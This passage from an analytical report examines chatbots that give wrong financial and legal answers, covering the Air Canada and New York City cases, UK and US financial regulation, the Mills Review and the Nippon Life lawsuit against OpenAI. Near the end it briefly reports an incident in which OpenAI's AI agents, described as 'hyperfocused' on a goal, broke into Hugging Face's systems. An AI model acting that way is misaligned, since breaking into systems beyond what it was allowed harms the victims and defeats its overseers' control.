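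Moffatt had a strong case because the correct rule was in writing, the loss was easy to calculate, and a screenshot showed the chatbot's answer. Someone who asks a bank's chatbot about an overdraft and closes the window may have no proof of the answer. The case is also weaker evidence about modern AI than many commentators assume, because the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may have been repeating an outdated answer written by an employee.

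New York City's chatbot was a language model, and its errors were more serious. The city launched it in October 2023 to help people run a business. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported what it had told journalists who asked about everyday legal questions:

- Asked whether landlords had to accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers, it said no. City law forbids most landlords from turning them away for that reason.
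- Asked whether an employer could take a share of workers' tips, it said yes, which is illegal.
- Asked whether a shop could refuse cash, it said yes. The city has banned this since 2020, with a penalty of up to $1,000 for a first offence.

No business seems to have reported acting on these answers, so this is evidence of errors rather than losses. If a landlord had followed the advice, the worst harm would have fallen on a tenant, who would have lost a home without ever knowing that a chatbot was involved. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

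There seems to be no comparable ruling from 2025 or 2026 about a bank's or insurer's chatbot. Yet all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. Many older chatbots choose from prewritten replies, which makes them less likely to invent a rule. A bank can also check its record of the conversation and privately refund a customer who complains. If Air Canada had paid Moffatt in early 2023, there would have been no case. The absence of rulings is therefore weak evidence that these chatbots are accurate.

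### Debt advisers and corrected misinformation

Advice charities see some of the people who never reach a court. Citizens Advice, which gives regulated debt advice, told the Mills Review that its clients had acted on bad advice from language models, "leading to negative outcomes". Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* also mentions answers that lacked nuance or cited fictional cases. The charity's advisers struggled to get clients to believe them when a chatbot had given a different answer. Mills heard similar reports from debt advisers.

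Neither source reports what people asked, what they owed, who lost money or how much. Advisers, like lawyers, rarely meet anyone whose chatbot solved the problem. But the two accounts agree with each other and with Saturn's finding that some models told people in debt to pay the wrong creditors first.

Mills attributes part of the difficulty to the continued influence effect, in which misinformation keeps shaping people's decisions after a correction. The psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert demonstrated this in 1994 with a story about a warehouse fire. Participants read that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas for the fire. The correction had removed their explanation without supplying a new one. When the story offered another cause, such as arson, participants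 relied on the false one much less.

Something similar could easily happen with debt. A chatbot might tell someone in England that they can ignore a lender's letters because a credit card debt can't be enforced after six years. This is often roughly right, but not if the lender obtained a court judgment in the meantime. If an adviser says only "that's wrong, you need to reply", the rule still seems to make sense to the client. To give the client a better account, the adviser can explain that the six-year rule is real, that the judgment changes the position, and that the client can ask the court for affordable instalments.

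Mills suggests that AI may strengthen the effect, because people overestimate how accurate chatbots are. Nobody seems to have tested this on people in debt. A client can also ask the chatbot about the adviser's view, as Dela Torre did with her lawyer's letter. If the chatbot agrees with the client again, the adviser has to correct the same mistake twice.

Lawyers describe similar problems with accident claims and bankruptcy. *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients*, a 2025 commentary from Bloomberg Government, describes injured people asking chatbots how much their cases are worth and debtors asking which type of bankruptcy to file for. Wrong answers could be expensive. For example, someone who is told that a $60,000 claim is worth $20,000 may accept the insurer's first offer of $25,000 and lose $35,000 without knowing it.

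### Why most losses never become cases

Case reports can prove that a kind of harm happens. One well-documented ruling is enough to refute the claim that no reasonable customer would rely on a chatbot, and the ruling in Moffatt traced the whole sequence from question to loss. Case reports can also reveal causes of harm that a test of a chatbot's answers would miss, such as a client coming to distrust a lawyer's correct advice because of what a chatbot said.

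These cases and reports can't show how often the harm happens, because nobody knows how many similar errors went unrecorded. An invented citation enters Charlotin's list only if someone files it, the judge or the other side looks it up, the judge discusses it in a ruling, and Charlotin or one of his contacts finds that ruling.

*Pro Se Automation*, a study of about 4.6 million federal civil cases, gives an idea of how much AI-written material there is. For two decades, people without lawyers brought about 11% of these cases. The Decoder reports that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, or 41,490 cases, and that one complaint in five now contains AI-generated text. If that proportion applied to self-represented people that year, they filed about 8,300 complaints with AI text in federal courts alone:

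41,490 × 0.2 ≈ 8,300

Dividing Vaquill's count of 885 rulings by the 8,300 complaints would not give an error rate. The rulings come from all American courts over more than three years, most of the complaints may have contained no invented cases, and courts may have missed the invented cases in many of the rest. State courts receive many more such complaints. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection.

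Lists of errors also leave out the people whom chatbots helped, and it isn't clear how many there are. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes some research that found AI had little effect on outcomes and other research that found courts dismissed AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often. These dismissals don't prove that AI hurt people's chances, because those who now sue with AI may have weaker cases than those who sued without it.

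The losses least likely to surface are those where a wrong answer leads someone to do nothing. Consider a single British pensioner with an income of £200 a week, few savings and a home of her own. She asks a chatbot about Pension Credit, a benefit that tops up low incomes, and it tells her that homeowners don't qualify. In fact, the value of the home she lives in doesn't count. At 2025–26 rates, the benefit would have raised her income to £227.10 a week:

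annual loss = (£227.10 − £200) × 52 ≈ £1,409

If she finds out after three years, she will have missed out on about £4,200. She can normally recover only about £350 of that, because the government backdates claims by three months. If she never finds out, she will have no refusal or bill to dispute and will not complain. The government has no reason to notice either, since it saves the money. Hundreds of thousands of eligible pensioners already fail to claim, so a few thousand more would barely change the statistics.

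Court cases invented by chatbots are probably overrepresented in the evidence, because opposing lawyers look for them and judges write about them. Policies based mainly on court rulings would concentrate on fake citations, which are becoming less common, and neglect wrong answers about eligibility. Advice charities could help correct this by asking every new client whether they had consulted a chatbot, what answer they got and what they did as a result, and then checking the answer. This would still miss people who never seek advice, but it would properly measure for the first time how many clients arrive with a wrong answer and what they lost if they acted on it.

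## Financial and insurance regulation of chatbots

When a bank's or insurer's own chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer, the firm is responsible under much the same rules as if an employee had given it. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot usually has no such duties, even when the chatbot gives a more personal answer than a bank would risk giving. British regulators have given this difference a lot of attention since July 2026 but have so far made no new rules about it.

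### Banks, insurers and advisers

The main UK rule is the Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023. It requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, help customers pursue their financial objectives, and give them timely information they can understand. They must also monitor how customers fare and fix problems. The rules don't mention chatbots, but they cover them because they apply however a firm communicates.

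Published tests have made wrong chatbot answers easy to foresee. An isolated mistake might not breach the duty, but a bank would struggle to defend a chatbot it hadn't tested, or one it left running after customers complained about the same error. An advice firm whose chatbot recommends a particular investment must also meet the suitability standard that applies to its human advisers.

Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The FCA can penalise a manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas and the FCA shows that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA reminded firms in November that these obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. Buying the model from an AI company doesn't transfer them.

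Reasonable steps should include looking for errors where they are most likely. Suppose a travel insurer's chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month, 2,500 of them from customers with medical conditions. It gets 16% of those wrong, but only 0.2% of the rest:

errors = (2,500 × 0.16) + (47,500 × 0.002) = 400 + 95 = 495

The chatbot is about 99% accurate overall, but four-fifths of its errors affect customers with medical conditions, who ask only one question in 20. A manager who read 100 random conversations would have a 37% chance of finding no errors. If the manager instead read 100 conversations with customers who have medical conditions, they would find about 16 errors.

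The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice on subjects that include testing results across customer groups. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the FCA document's three main areas as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The examples introduce no new requirements, according to EconoTimes. However, a supervisor can ask a firm why it ignored them.

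In a speech the same day, the FCA's Jessica Rusu criticised firms for building tools that met no defined need, excluded vulnerable customers or had overstated capabilities, as Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*. The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O’Hanlon (2026) in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*. Here "overreliance" means dependence on suppliers, not customers accepting wrong answers.

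Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. Those failings concern AI in general, so the figure doesn't show how many firms have chatbots that mislead customers.

American stockbrokers have similar duties under the rules of FINRA, the industry body that supervises them. In a 2024 notice, FINRA told firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. A chatbot's messages to customers count as the firm's own communications, so they must be fair, balanced and not misleading, and the firm must supervise them and keep records. If the chatbot recommends a security to a retail customer, a separate federal rule, Regulation Best Interest, requires the firm to act in that customer's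 best interest.

At a brokerage firm, a qualified supervisor must generally approve in advance any message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, but the firm can review one-to-one messages afterwards. A chatbot that writes a different answer for each of thousands of customers fits neither category well. Nobody can approve an answer before the chatbot has written it, so in practice a firm has to approve the system's limits and then check samples of its answers.

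### A wrong answer about cover or a claim

Insurers also have more specific duties. Suppose an insurer's own chatbot gives a British homeowner a wrong answer about damage from burst pipes. How the FCA's insurance rules apply depends on when the chatbot gives that answer.

| The chatbot's mistake | Main UK duties | What the customer may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale, it says the policy covers burst pipes, but the policy excludes them | Communicate clearly, fairly and without misleading; offer only a policy consistent with the customer's needs | The cost of repairs that a different policy would have covered |
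| After a leak, it says the policy doesn't cover the damage, but it does | Give reasonable guidance to help the customer claim | A valid claim that the customer never makes |
| It gives 90 days to report the leak, but the policy allows 30 | Give reasonable guidance; don't reject a claim unreasonably | The claim, if the insurer enforces the deadline |

The customer who was given the wrong deadline has a fairly good chance of getting the claim paid. Except in cases of fraud, the FCA treats it as unreasonable for an insurer to reject a claim because the consumer broke a policy condition, unless the breach is connected to the circumstances of the claim. If reporting the leak late didn't make the damage worse or harder to assess, the insurer would probably have to pay. A record of the chatbot's answer would also help the customer.

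A customer who never claims is in a worse position, because they have no rejection to complain about. But the insurer may hold both the policy and the conversation. It could regularly sample chats in which its chatbot said something wasn't covered, compare each answer with the policy, and contact the customers it had misled. The rules don't prescribe this, but the duty to monitor outcomes is a strong reason to do it.

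In the EU, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors in August 2025, explaining how existing insurance law applies to AI without creating new duties. EIOPA asked insurers to take measures in proportion to the risk, on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Insurers remain responsible for tools they buy from others. EU law also requires anyone selling insurance to act honestly, fairly and professionally in the customer's best interests.

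The EU's AI Act adds little protection against wrong answers about insurance cover. Its strictest insurance provisions apply to systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, not to chatbots that only explain policies. The Act does require that customers can tell such a chatbot is AI, but this won't help them spot a wrong answer about whether their policy covers burst pipes.

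American states regulate insurance themselves and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). About half of them have adopted its December 2023 model bulletin, which tells insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI, including AI from suppliers, and states that existing laws on unfair claims practices apply.

The NAIC's model law on claims, which many states follow in some form, prohibits an insurer from knowingly misrepresenting a policy's provisions to claimants. An insurer violates it only if the misrepresentation is flagrant or happens often enough to indicate a general business practice. One employee's mistake would rarely meet that standard, but a chatbot that gives every customer the same wrong answer could reach the required frequency within days. Proving that the insurer acted "knowingly" would be harder, at least until complaints had alerted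 it to the error.

### When a reply becomes regulated advice

General-purpose chatbots raise the more basic question of whether their makers need a licence. In the UK, a company needs authorisation to carry on a regulated activity by way of business. In an informal reply to a business, published by the DRCF, the FCA explained that legislation defines these activities, mainly in the Regulated Activities Order of 2001. So the FCA can interpret the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that don't, but can't change it.

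For investments, most authorised firms give regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation, which must meet four conditions:

- It recommends a step such as buying, selling or holding.
- It concerns a particular investment, not a general type.
- It presents the investment as suitable for the person, or takes account of their circumstances.
- It isn't addressed only to the public at large.

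The test for unauthorised companies, which include the makers of general-purpose chatbots, is broader. Advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment can be enough, even if it isn't tailored to anyone.

A 34-year-old nurse might tell a general-purpose chatbot about her salary, £15,000 in savings and £3,000 credit card debt, and ask what to do.

| What the chatbot tells her | Likely status in UK law |
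|---|---|
| A stocks and shares ISA shelters investment gains from tax | Information |
| She should keep £6,000 in cash and put £9,000 in a global share fund | Tailored to her, but not about a particular investment, so generally not regulated advice |
| One named global fund suits her best | Has the content of a personal recommendation |
| She should use £3,000 of the savings to clear the credit card first | Possibly debt counselling, a separate regulated activity that needn't involve recommending a product |

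Whether to invest the £9,000 probably matters much more to her than which of two similar global funds she chooses, but the chatbot's reply meets the definition of investment advice only if it names a fund. Chatbots sometimes name funds without being asked, as with the Vanguard recommendations in Choukhmane's simulations.

Whether a reply is regulated depends on both its content and whether the company is giving advice by way of business. The FCA considers how regularly the company carries on the activity, whether it has a commercial element, how large it is, and what share of the company's activities it makes up. For investment advice, the activity generally has to amount to a business in its own right.

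These factors conflict for a general-purpose chatbot. If it gave a billion replies and one in 1,000 recommended a particular investment, it would have made a million recommendations, far more than any advice firm. But those would be only 0.1% of its replies, and its users pay for a general assistant or pay nothing. An AI company could reasonably argue that it isn't in the business of investment advice. That argument would be much weaker if the company advertised the chatbot as a way to choose investments or earned a fee when users bought them.

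The Order also excludes some advice from overseas companies that have no permanent place of business in the UK, if the customer approached them and was not prompted by unlawful promotion. Whether this exclusion protects an American AI company could depend on which of its subsidiaries provides the chatbot and what its British offices do.

In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, challenges the FCA's view that users of general-purpose chatbots aren't receiving regulated advice. Fatchett tested that view by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice, but also acknowledges "genuine legal complications".

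The argument is strong on content, since a reply that names a fund for the nurse is hard to distinguish from an adviser's recommendation. It is weaker on the business test, which no court appears to have applied to a general-purpose chatbot. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA now accepts that such questions can be complex, especially when a language model relies on personalised context.

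A ruling in Fatchett's favour wouldn't automatically help someone who had already lost money. The ombudsman and the compensation scheme mainly cover authorised firms, and the AI company would still be unauthorised. The FCA could prosecute it or ask a court to order repayment, but the more likely result would be a change in what the chatbot says to British users.

### The nurse's conversation in other countries

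Other countries draw the boundary in different places, mainly because they disagree about generic advice and about impersonal publications.

| Place | What generally needs a licence | Must the advice concern a particular product? | Treatment of impersonal material |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Advice on the merits of an investment, given as a business | Yes | Excludes periodicals and news or information services whose main purpose isn't investment advice |
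| US | Advice about securities, given for compensation as a business | Not always | Excludes genuine publications of general and regular circulation |
| EU | Personal recommendations about financial instruments, given as a regular business | Yes | Excludes recommendations issued only to the public |
| Australia | Opinions or recommendations intended to influence decisions about financial products | No, a class of products is enough | Exempts some newspapers and broadcasters |

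The American exclusion for publications comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied it to Christopher Lowe, who kept selling investment newsletters after the SEC had revoked his company's registration. The Court held that he could publish without registering as long as the advice stayed impersonal and didn't become a person-to-person relationship. A chatbot that writes a portfolio for one user's savings, debts and plans looks much more like that kind of relationship, which the Act still covers, than like a newsletter that gives every subscriber the same text.

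The SEC, which regulates American investment advisers, has also treated advice on whether to hold securities at all as potentially investment advice. An American in the nurse's position could therefore receive investment advice before the chatbot named a fund. The AI company would still dispute whether it was in the business of advising and whether a general subscription counted as compensation for advice. There seems to be no ruling on either point for a general-purpose chatbot.

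EU law, like the British test for authorised firms, concentrates on personal recommendations. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told regulated firms in 2024 that their duty to act in clients' best interests applies when they use AI. In 2025 it warned consumers that publicly available AI tools may give outdated or wrong answers, and that financial regulators don't supervise these tools. Like the FCA, ESMA alerted users to this gap in supervision but did not close it.

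Australia probably has the broadest definition, and one of its rulings limits the protection a disclaimer gives. Staff at Westpac, a large bank, telephoned customers and encouraged them to move their pension savings into Westpac accounts. They said at the start that the advice was general and did not take the customer's personal needs into account. In 2021 the High Court held that it was still personal advice, because a reasonable person might have expected Westpac to have considered the customer's circumstances. A chatbot that begins with a similar notice and then discusses someone's salary and debts could also be giving personal advice under this test, if its maker is carrying on a financial services business.

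### What the Mills Review proposed

Mills presented seven recommendations to the FCA's board on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), Mills considers the existing regulatory perimeter broadly sound, with most of the pressure on it coming from general-purpose AI. The first recommendation sets out a staged response.

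| Stage | What it involves | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter review, within three to six months | Study how people use general-purpose chatbots for money, what harm results and how the law applies | FCA |
| Monitoring | Track reliance, evidence of harm and how AI companies earn money from financial questions | FCA |
| Graduated intervention | Make rules for specific activities without requiring full authorisation | FCA, with the Treasury where it must designate an activity |
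| New powers | Let the FCA use some powers that now depend on the Treasury or another regulator | Government and Parliament |

A perimeter review would cover savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Its lawyers would examine the issues in the nurse's conversation, including where guidance becomes advice and how the business test applies to general-purpose tools. They would also consider when a reply amounts to a financial promotion or to arranging a deal. The FCA would then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave both alone. Clearer guidance could come quickly because it needs no legislation.

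The Mills Review recommended that the FCA consider reviewing the regulatory perimeter within three to six months. Some coverage has treated this as a commitment. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* says the FCA "has given itself" three to six months, and A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA "will review" the perimeter in that time.

The FCA would monitor chatbots for evidence of harm and for referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing, in which a chatbot steers users towards certain firms. These can make a chatbot's incentives resemble a salesperson's. The FCA would also talk to AI companies early, to detect risks before it needed to intervene abruptly.

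**Graduated intervention.** Mills wants the FCA to act only if there is evidence of consumer harm, market distortion or companies exploiting gaps between rules. One possible tool is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury names an activity and the FCA regulates it without requiring every company that does it to be authorised. The Treasury has already used this regime for short selling.

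The Treasury could, for example, designate the activity of recommending particular investments to UK consumers through a general-purpose AI tool. The FCA could then require that the chatbot ask about debts and time horizon before naming a product, and link to a free guidance service. Mills doesn't propose a specific rule, but this example shows why the approach might suit general-purpose chatbots, as the rule would apply only to a few kinds of reply. The hard part would be drafting a definition that covered these replies but excluded ordinary search engines and online forums.

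Mills suggests that the FCA might get direct powers under the Designated Activities Regime, instead of relying on the Treasury to act first. The FCA and other regulators could also get direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. That Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority decide whether a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without first going to court.

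Another suggestion is to strengthen the FCA's powers over critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Those powers currently cover only systemic issues. They would be useful if one AI company's outage disabled several banks, but they are a poor fit for wrong answers about pensions or tax thresholds, which a supplier can give even when its service is running reliably.

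### The FCA's response

Rusu gave the FCA's main reply in her October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the FCA is incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its existing work. The FCA also wants firms' reports of major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses. These reports could be useful evidence about wrong answers, but they would come from regulated firms, not the makers of general-purpose chatbots.

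Rusu asked those companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate, but set no deadline. The FCA would have difficulty compelling the companies to comply because it regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit. Even full compliance might achieve little, since general warnings have had weak and inconsistent effects in experiments. The best argument for the request is that most consumers don't know they would have no formal route to redress, and they could learn this from a specific notice.

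Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out campaigning for new legislation on AI. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that she considers this proportionate. Her position is hard to reconcile with Mills's long-term recommendation, because the FCA can't get the new powers without legislation. The FCA could still carry out other proposals, such as completing the perimeter review and changing its guidance.

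The FCA's tone became firmer in November, but about a different kind of product. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as making a payment as well as answer questions. Albu reports that:

- calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorisation
- the FCA will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary
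- AI providers should back their disclaimers with operational safeguards
- the FCA plans a "policy sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology companies

A product can also cross the regulatory perimeter as it develops. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that first presents financial information and later adds functions that need authorisation. For instance, a chatbot that compares loans might start arranging them. Its maker would have to reassess the legal position with each new function. On 30 November the FCA added that AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

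The attention to agents is reasonable because an agent can move money before its owner notices a mistake. But rules about payments do little for someone who acts on a chatbot's answer themselves, and a wrong answer can cost them thousands of pounds in pension tax. By early December the FCA didn't appear to have published a perimeter review. Mills's six months end on 6 January 2027.

### Equal rules or access to help

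Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) notes that MPs had criticised the regulators before the review appeared. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were taking a wait-and-see approach to AI that exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA for comprehensive, practical guidance for firms by the end of the year. The October examples partly meet this request, but because they are for regulated firms, they don't help someone who has had a wrong answer from ChatGPT.

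Regulated firms complain instead that they must compete with companies that don't follow the same rules. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes a competitive tension between these firms and AI platforms outside the regulatory perimeter. A pension provider needs the FCA's permission to offer even targeted support, which isn't tailored to the individual. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't need that permission, even though it can give more personal answers based on everything a user has told it.

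The firms have a point, but they also benefit if regulation makes free chatbots less useful. Some of the difference is justified, because a pension provider earns money from the products it recommends, whereas an AI company that charges a flat subscription gains nothing when the nurse picks one fund over another. That would change if fund companies paid for recommendations, so such payments would be a sensible trigger for stricter rules, even before anyone could show that customers had lost money.

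Requiring full authorisation could also leave people without help. An authorised adviser has to ensure that its advice is suitable, keep records, and help fund the ombudsman and the compensation scheme. An AI company might have its chatbot refuse to discuss British users' money rather than meet these requirements for a small share of its conversations. Most of those users have no adviser, and some would probably switch to a less careful chatbot whose maker ignored British law.

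The earlier example of 100 savers about to cash in their pension pots gives a rough idea of what refusals might cost. Refusing to answer would have cost 90 of them about £4,900 each and protected nobody in the group. The people it would protect are savers who were already going to spread their withdrawals. If wrong answers persuade 10% of them to cash in, refusals break even only when:

number of careful savers × 10% × £4,900 = 90 × £4,900

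number of careful savers = 900

So nine careful savers would have to ask for every one who was about to make the mistake. This ratio would change with different error rates and losses, and it assumes that everyone acts on the answer. But it shows why even a fairly high error rate isn't enough to justify making chatbots refuse to answer.

Sanders's *'An essential guiding light for firms'* (2026) reports that experts broadly welcomed the FCA's AI review, although some warned that regulators and firms needed to be aligned. Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reports that wealth and advice firms particularly liked the parts about using AI to make advice cheaper or to offer other forms of guidance. If regulated firms could offer something nearly as convenient as ChatGPT, some of their customers would get the protection they wrongly believe they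 have now.

### A public AI money service

Mills's seventh recommendation is for a "trusted public-interest AI-enabled financial capability service" to give everyone access to reliable AI guidance on understanding and managing their money. Mills worries that unequal access to good tools could widen existing gaps. Saturn's test gives some support for this, since free models failed more often than paid ones.

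A public service would have some clear advantages. It could use current official pages, ask the same questions as a good human guide and refer people in debt to a free adviser. It would have no reason to favour a particular fund. Its operator could publish error rates and correct a mistake for all users at once, and people could hold a public body responsible for the accuracy of its guidance.

GOV.UK Chat's omissions and refusals show that official sources aren't enough. If a public money service refused to discuss the nurse's £15,000, she would probably go back to ChatGPT. If it told her which fund to buy, it would need authorisation or an exemption, and someone would have to pay when its advice was unsuitable. The most useful version might do everything short of naming a product, including advising her on whether to clear the card and how much to keep in cash. Even this would need care,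 because recommending how to repay a particular debt can be a regulated activity.

The public service could substantially reduce total losses only if many people used it. In the earlier invented example, ten million questions led to about 57,000 uncompensated losses a year. If the service answered a tenth of those questions instead of the chatbots and halved the rate of loss on them, it would prevent about 2,850 losses. Cutting the rate of loss by a tenth across all the chatbots would prevent twice as many. The service would therefore be a poor substitute for improving the chatbots people already use.

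A chatbot might do more good for people who don't ask anyone for advice, such as a pensioner who doesn't know she qualifies for Pension Credit, but it won't reach them if it waits for questions. Somebody would have to use benefit or tax records to find these people and contact them first, which would require a legal basis for sharing the data and a way to convince them that the message wasn't a scam.

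## Licensing rules on legal advice applied to chatbots

Every US state bars people without a licence from practising law, and an insurer has asked a federal court to apply one of these rules to ChatGPT. The rules cover certain kinds of help, whether or not the help is correct. A chatbot could break them even by correctly telling a tenant how to recover a deposit, so they are an imprecise way of protecting people from bad answers.

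### What states reserve for lawyers

Unauthorised practice of law means providing, without a licence, legal services that a jurisdiction reserves for lawyers. Each state defines these services for itself, often broadly. In Illinois, according to rulings cited by Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, practising law includes preparing court papers, drafting all kinds of legal documents and giving clients almost any advice connected with the law. People may represent themselves, but this exemption doesn't cover an unlicensed friend who advises them.

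States used to have looser rules on who could practise law. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an 1842 New Hampshire law that let any citizen over 21 practise. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court refused to accept a brief signed by an unlicensed agent, explaining that the licensing rule protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, companies began competing with lawyers for legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services, so the rules have protected lawyers' business as well as the public.

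Courts have generally let nonlawyers publish legal information but not apply it to someone else's case. In 1967, New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey to sell *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions. Dacey had no personal relationship with his readers. In 1978, Florida's Supreme Court let Marilyn Brumbaugh, who ran a secretarial service, sell divorce forms and type in her customers' answers, but not advise customers on which forms to use or how to complete them.

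Software that asks questions and fills in forms doesn't fit neatly into either category. In 1999 a federal judge banned one such program, Quicken Family Lawyer, from sale in Texas. Within months the state legislature legalised these products, provided they carried a clear warning that they were no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeal court lifted the ban. But in 2007 another federal appeal court ruled against the operator of a bankruptcy website, partly because its software chose which property customers could claim to keep.

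A general-purpose chatbot can do all of these things in one conversation. Its explanation of how small claims courts work resembles Dacey's book, but when it reads someone's letters and drafts a motion, it does more than the bankruptcy website did.

England and Wales restrict much less legal work than American states do. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, including conducting litigation, appearing in court and some property and probate work. General legal advice is not among them, although immigration advice has its own rules. Anyone who doesn't pretend to be a solicitor may tell a tenant whether the tenant has a good claim. A chatbot's maker would probably need authorisation only if the chatbot began running people's court cases. Comparing British and American users could help show whether the stricter American rules prevent losses, but nobody seems to have done this.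 A comparison might find little difference so far, because American states have hardly enforced their rules against general-purpose chatbots.

### The three claims against OpenAI

After Graciela Dela Torre used ChatGPT to try to reopen a disability claim she had settled, the insurer sued OpenAI on three claims under Illinois law.

| Claim | What the insurer has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
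| Interference with a contract | OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it, without justification | Whether OpenAI knew or intended anything about one user's settlement |
| Abuse of process | Dela Torre misused court procedures for an ulterior purpose, and OpenAI helped her | Proving her motive, and that OpenAI's help makes it responsible |
| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence | Whether writing replies to a user's prompts counts as practising |

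The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and a permanent order against OpenAI practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill (RTÉ). It described ChatGPT as a tool that predicts likely outputs and can't have the knowledge needed to interfere with a contract (Mealey's, *OpenAI*, 2026). It also argued that the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026).

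The insurer sued OpenAI, so the argument that ChatGPT isn't a person is weaker than it sounds. A speaker at a webinar covered by Thomson Reuters also said that the corporation behind an AI system is a legal person even if the system isn't. The court held the operator of the bankruptcy website responsible, though the website wasn't a person either.

OpenAI has a better argument about knowledge and intent. Kalish reports the insurer's reply that OpenAI showed its intent through the way it trained the model and knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. But automated monitoring for abuse is very different from knowing the terms of one woman's settlement. The insurer also cited OpenAI's account of a 2026 incident in which its AI agents, which OpenAI had described as "hyperfocused" on their goal, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That incident involved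 different models doing a different task, so it is weak evidence about a conversation in January 2025.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT for advancing access to justice while calling it a word predictor. The two descriptions are compatible, since a law book can also help people without intending anything. But unlike a law book, ChatGPT read a lawyer's letter and drafted a reply, and the licensing claim depends more on what it did than on whether it intended anything.

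The court may never decide whether a chatbot can practise law. The insurer relied on a mid-1800s statute about unlicensed persons and did not plead the 1917 ban on corporations practising law, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. A judge could reject the licensing claim for that reason alone. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* points out that the other two claims don't require a ruling on whether AI can practise law, so the insurer could still win on those.

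In July, Forrest and Caravello said on *Containment and Counsel*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, that OpenAI's motion was on hold while the court considered reassigning the case. The motion was still pending on 9 October, and the court appears not to have ruled on it by early December.

The plaintiff is the insurer, the opponent of Dela Torre, who got the bad advice. Interference and abuse of process claims protect people from harm caused by someone else's use of the courts. If the insurer wins on either claim, it will recover its legal costs, but Dela Torre will get nothing, and the ruling would do little for other misled users. An AI company that lost might train its chatbot to avoid annoying users' opponents, which would not necessarily improve its advice to users.

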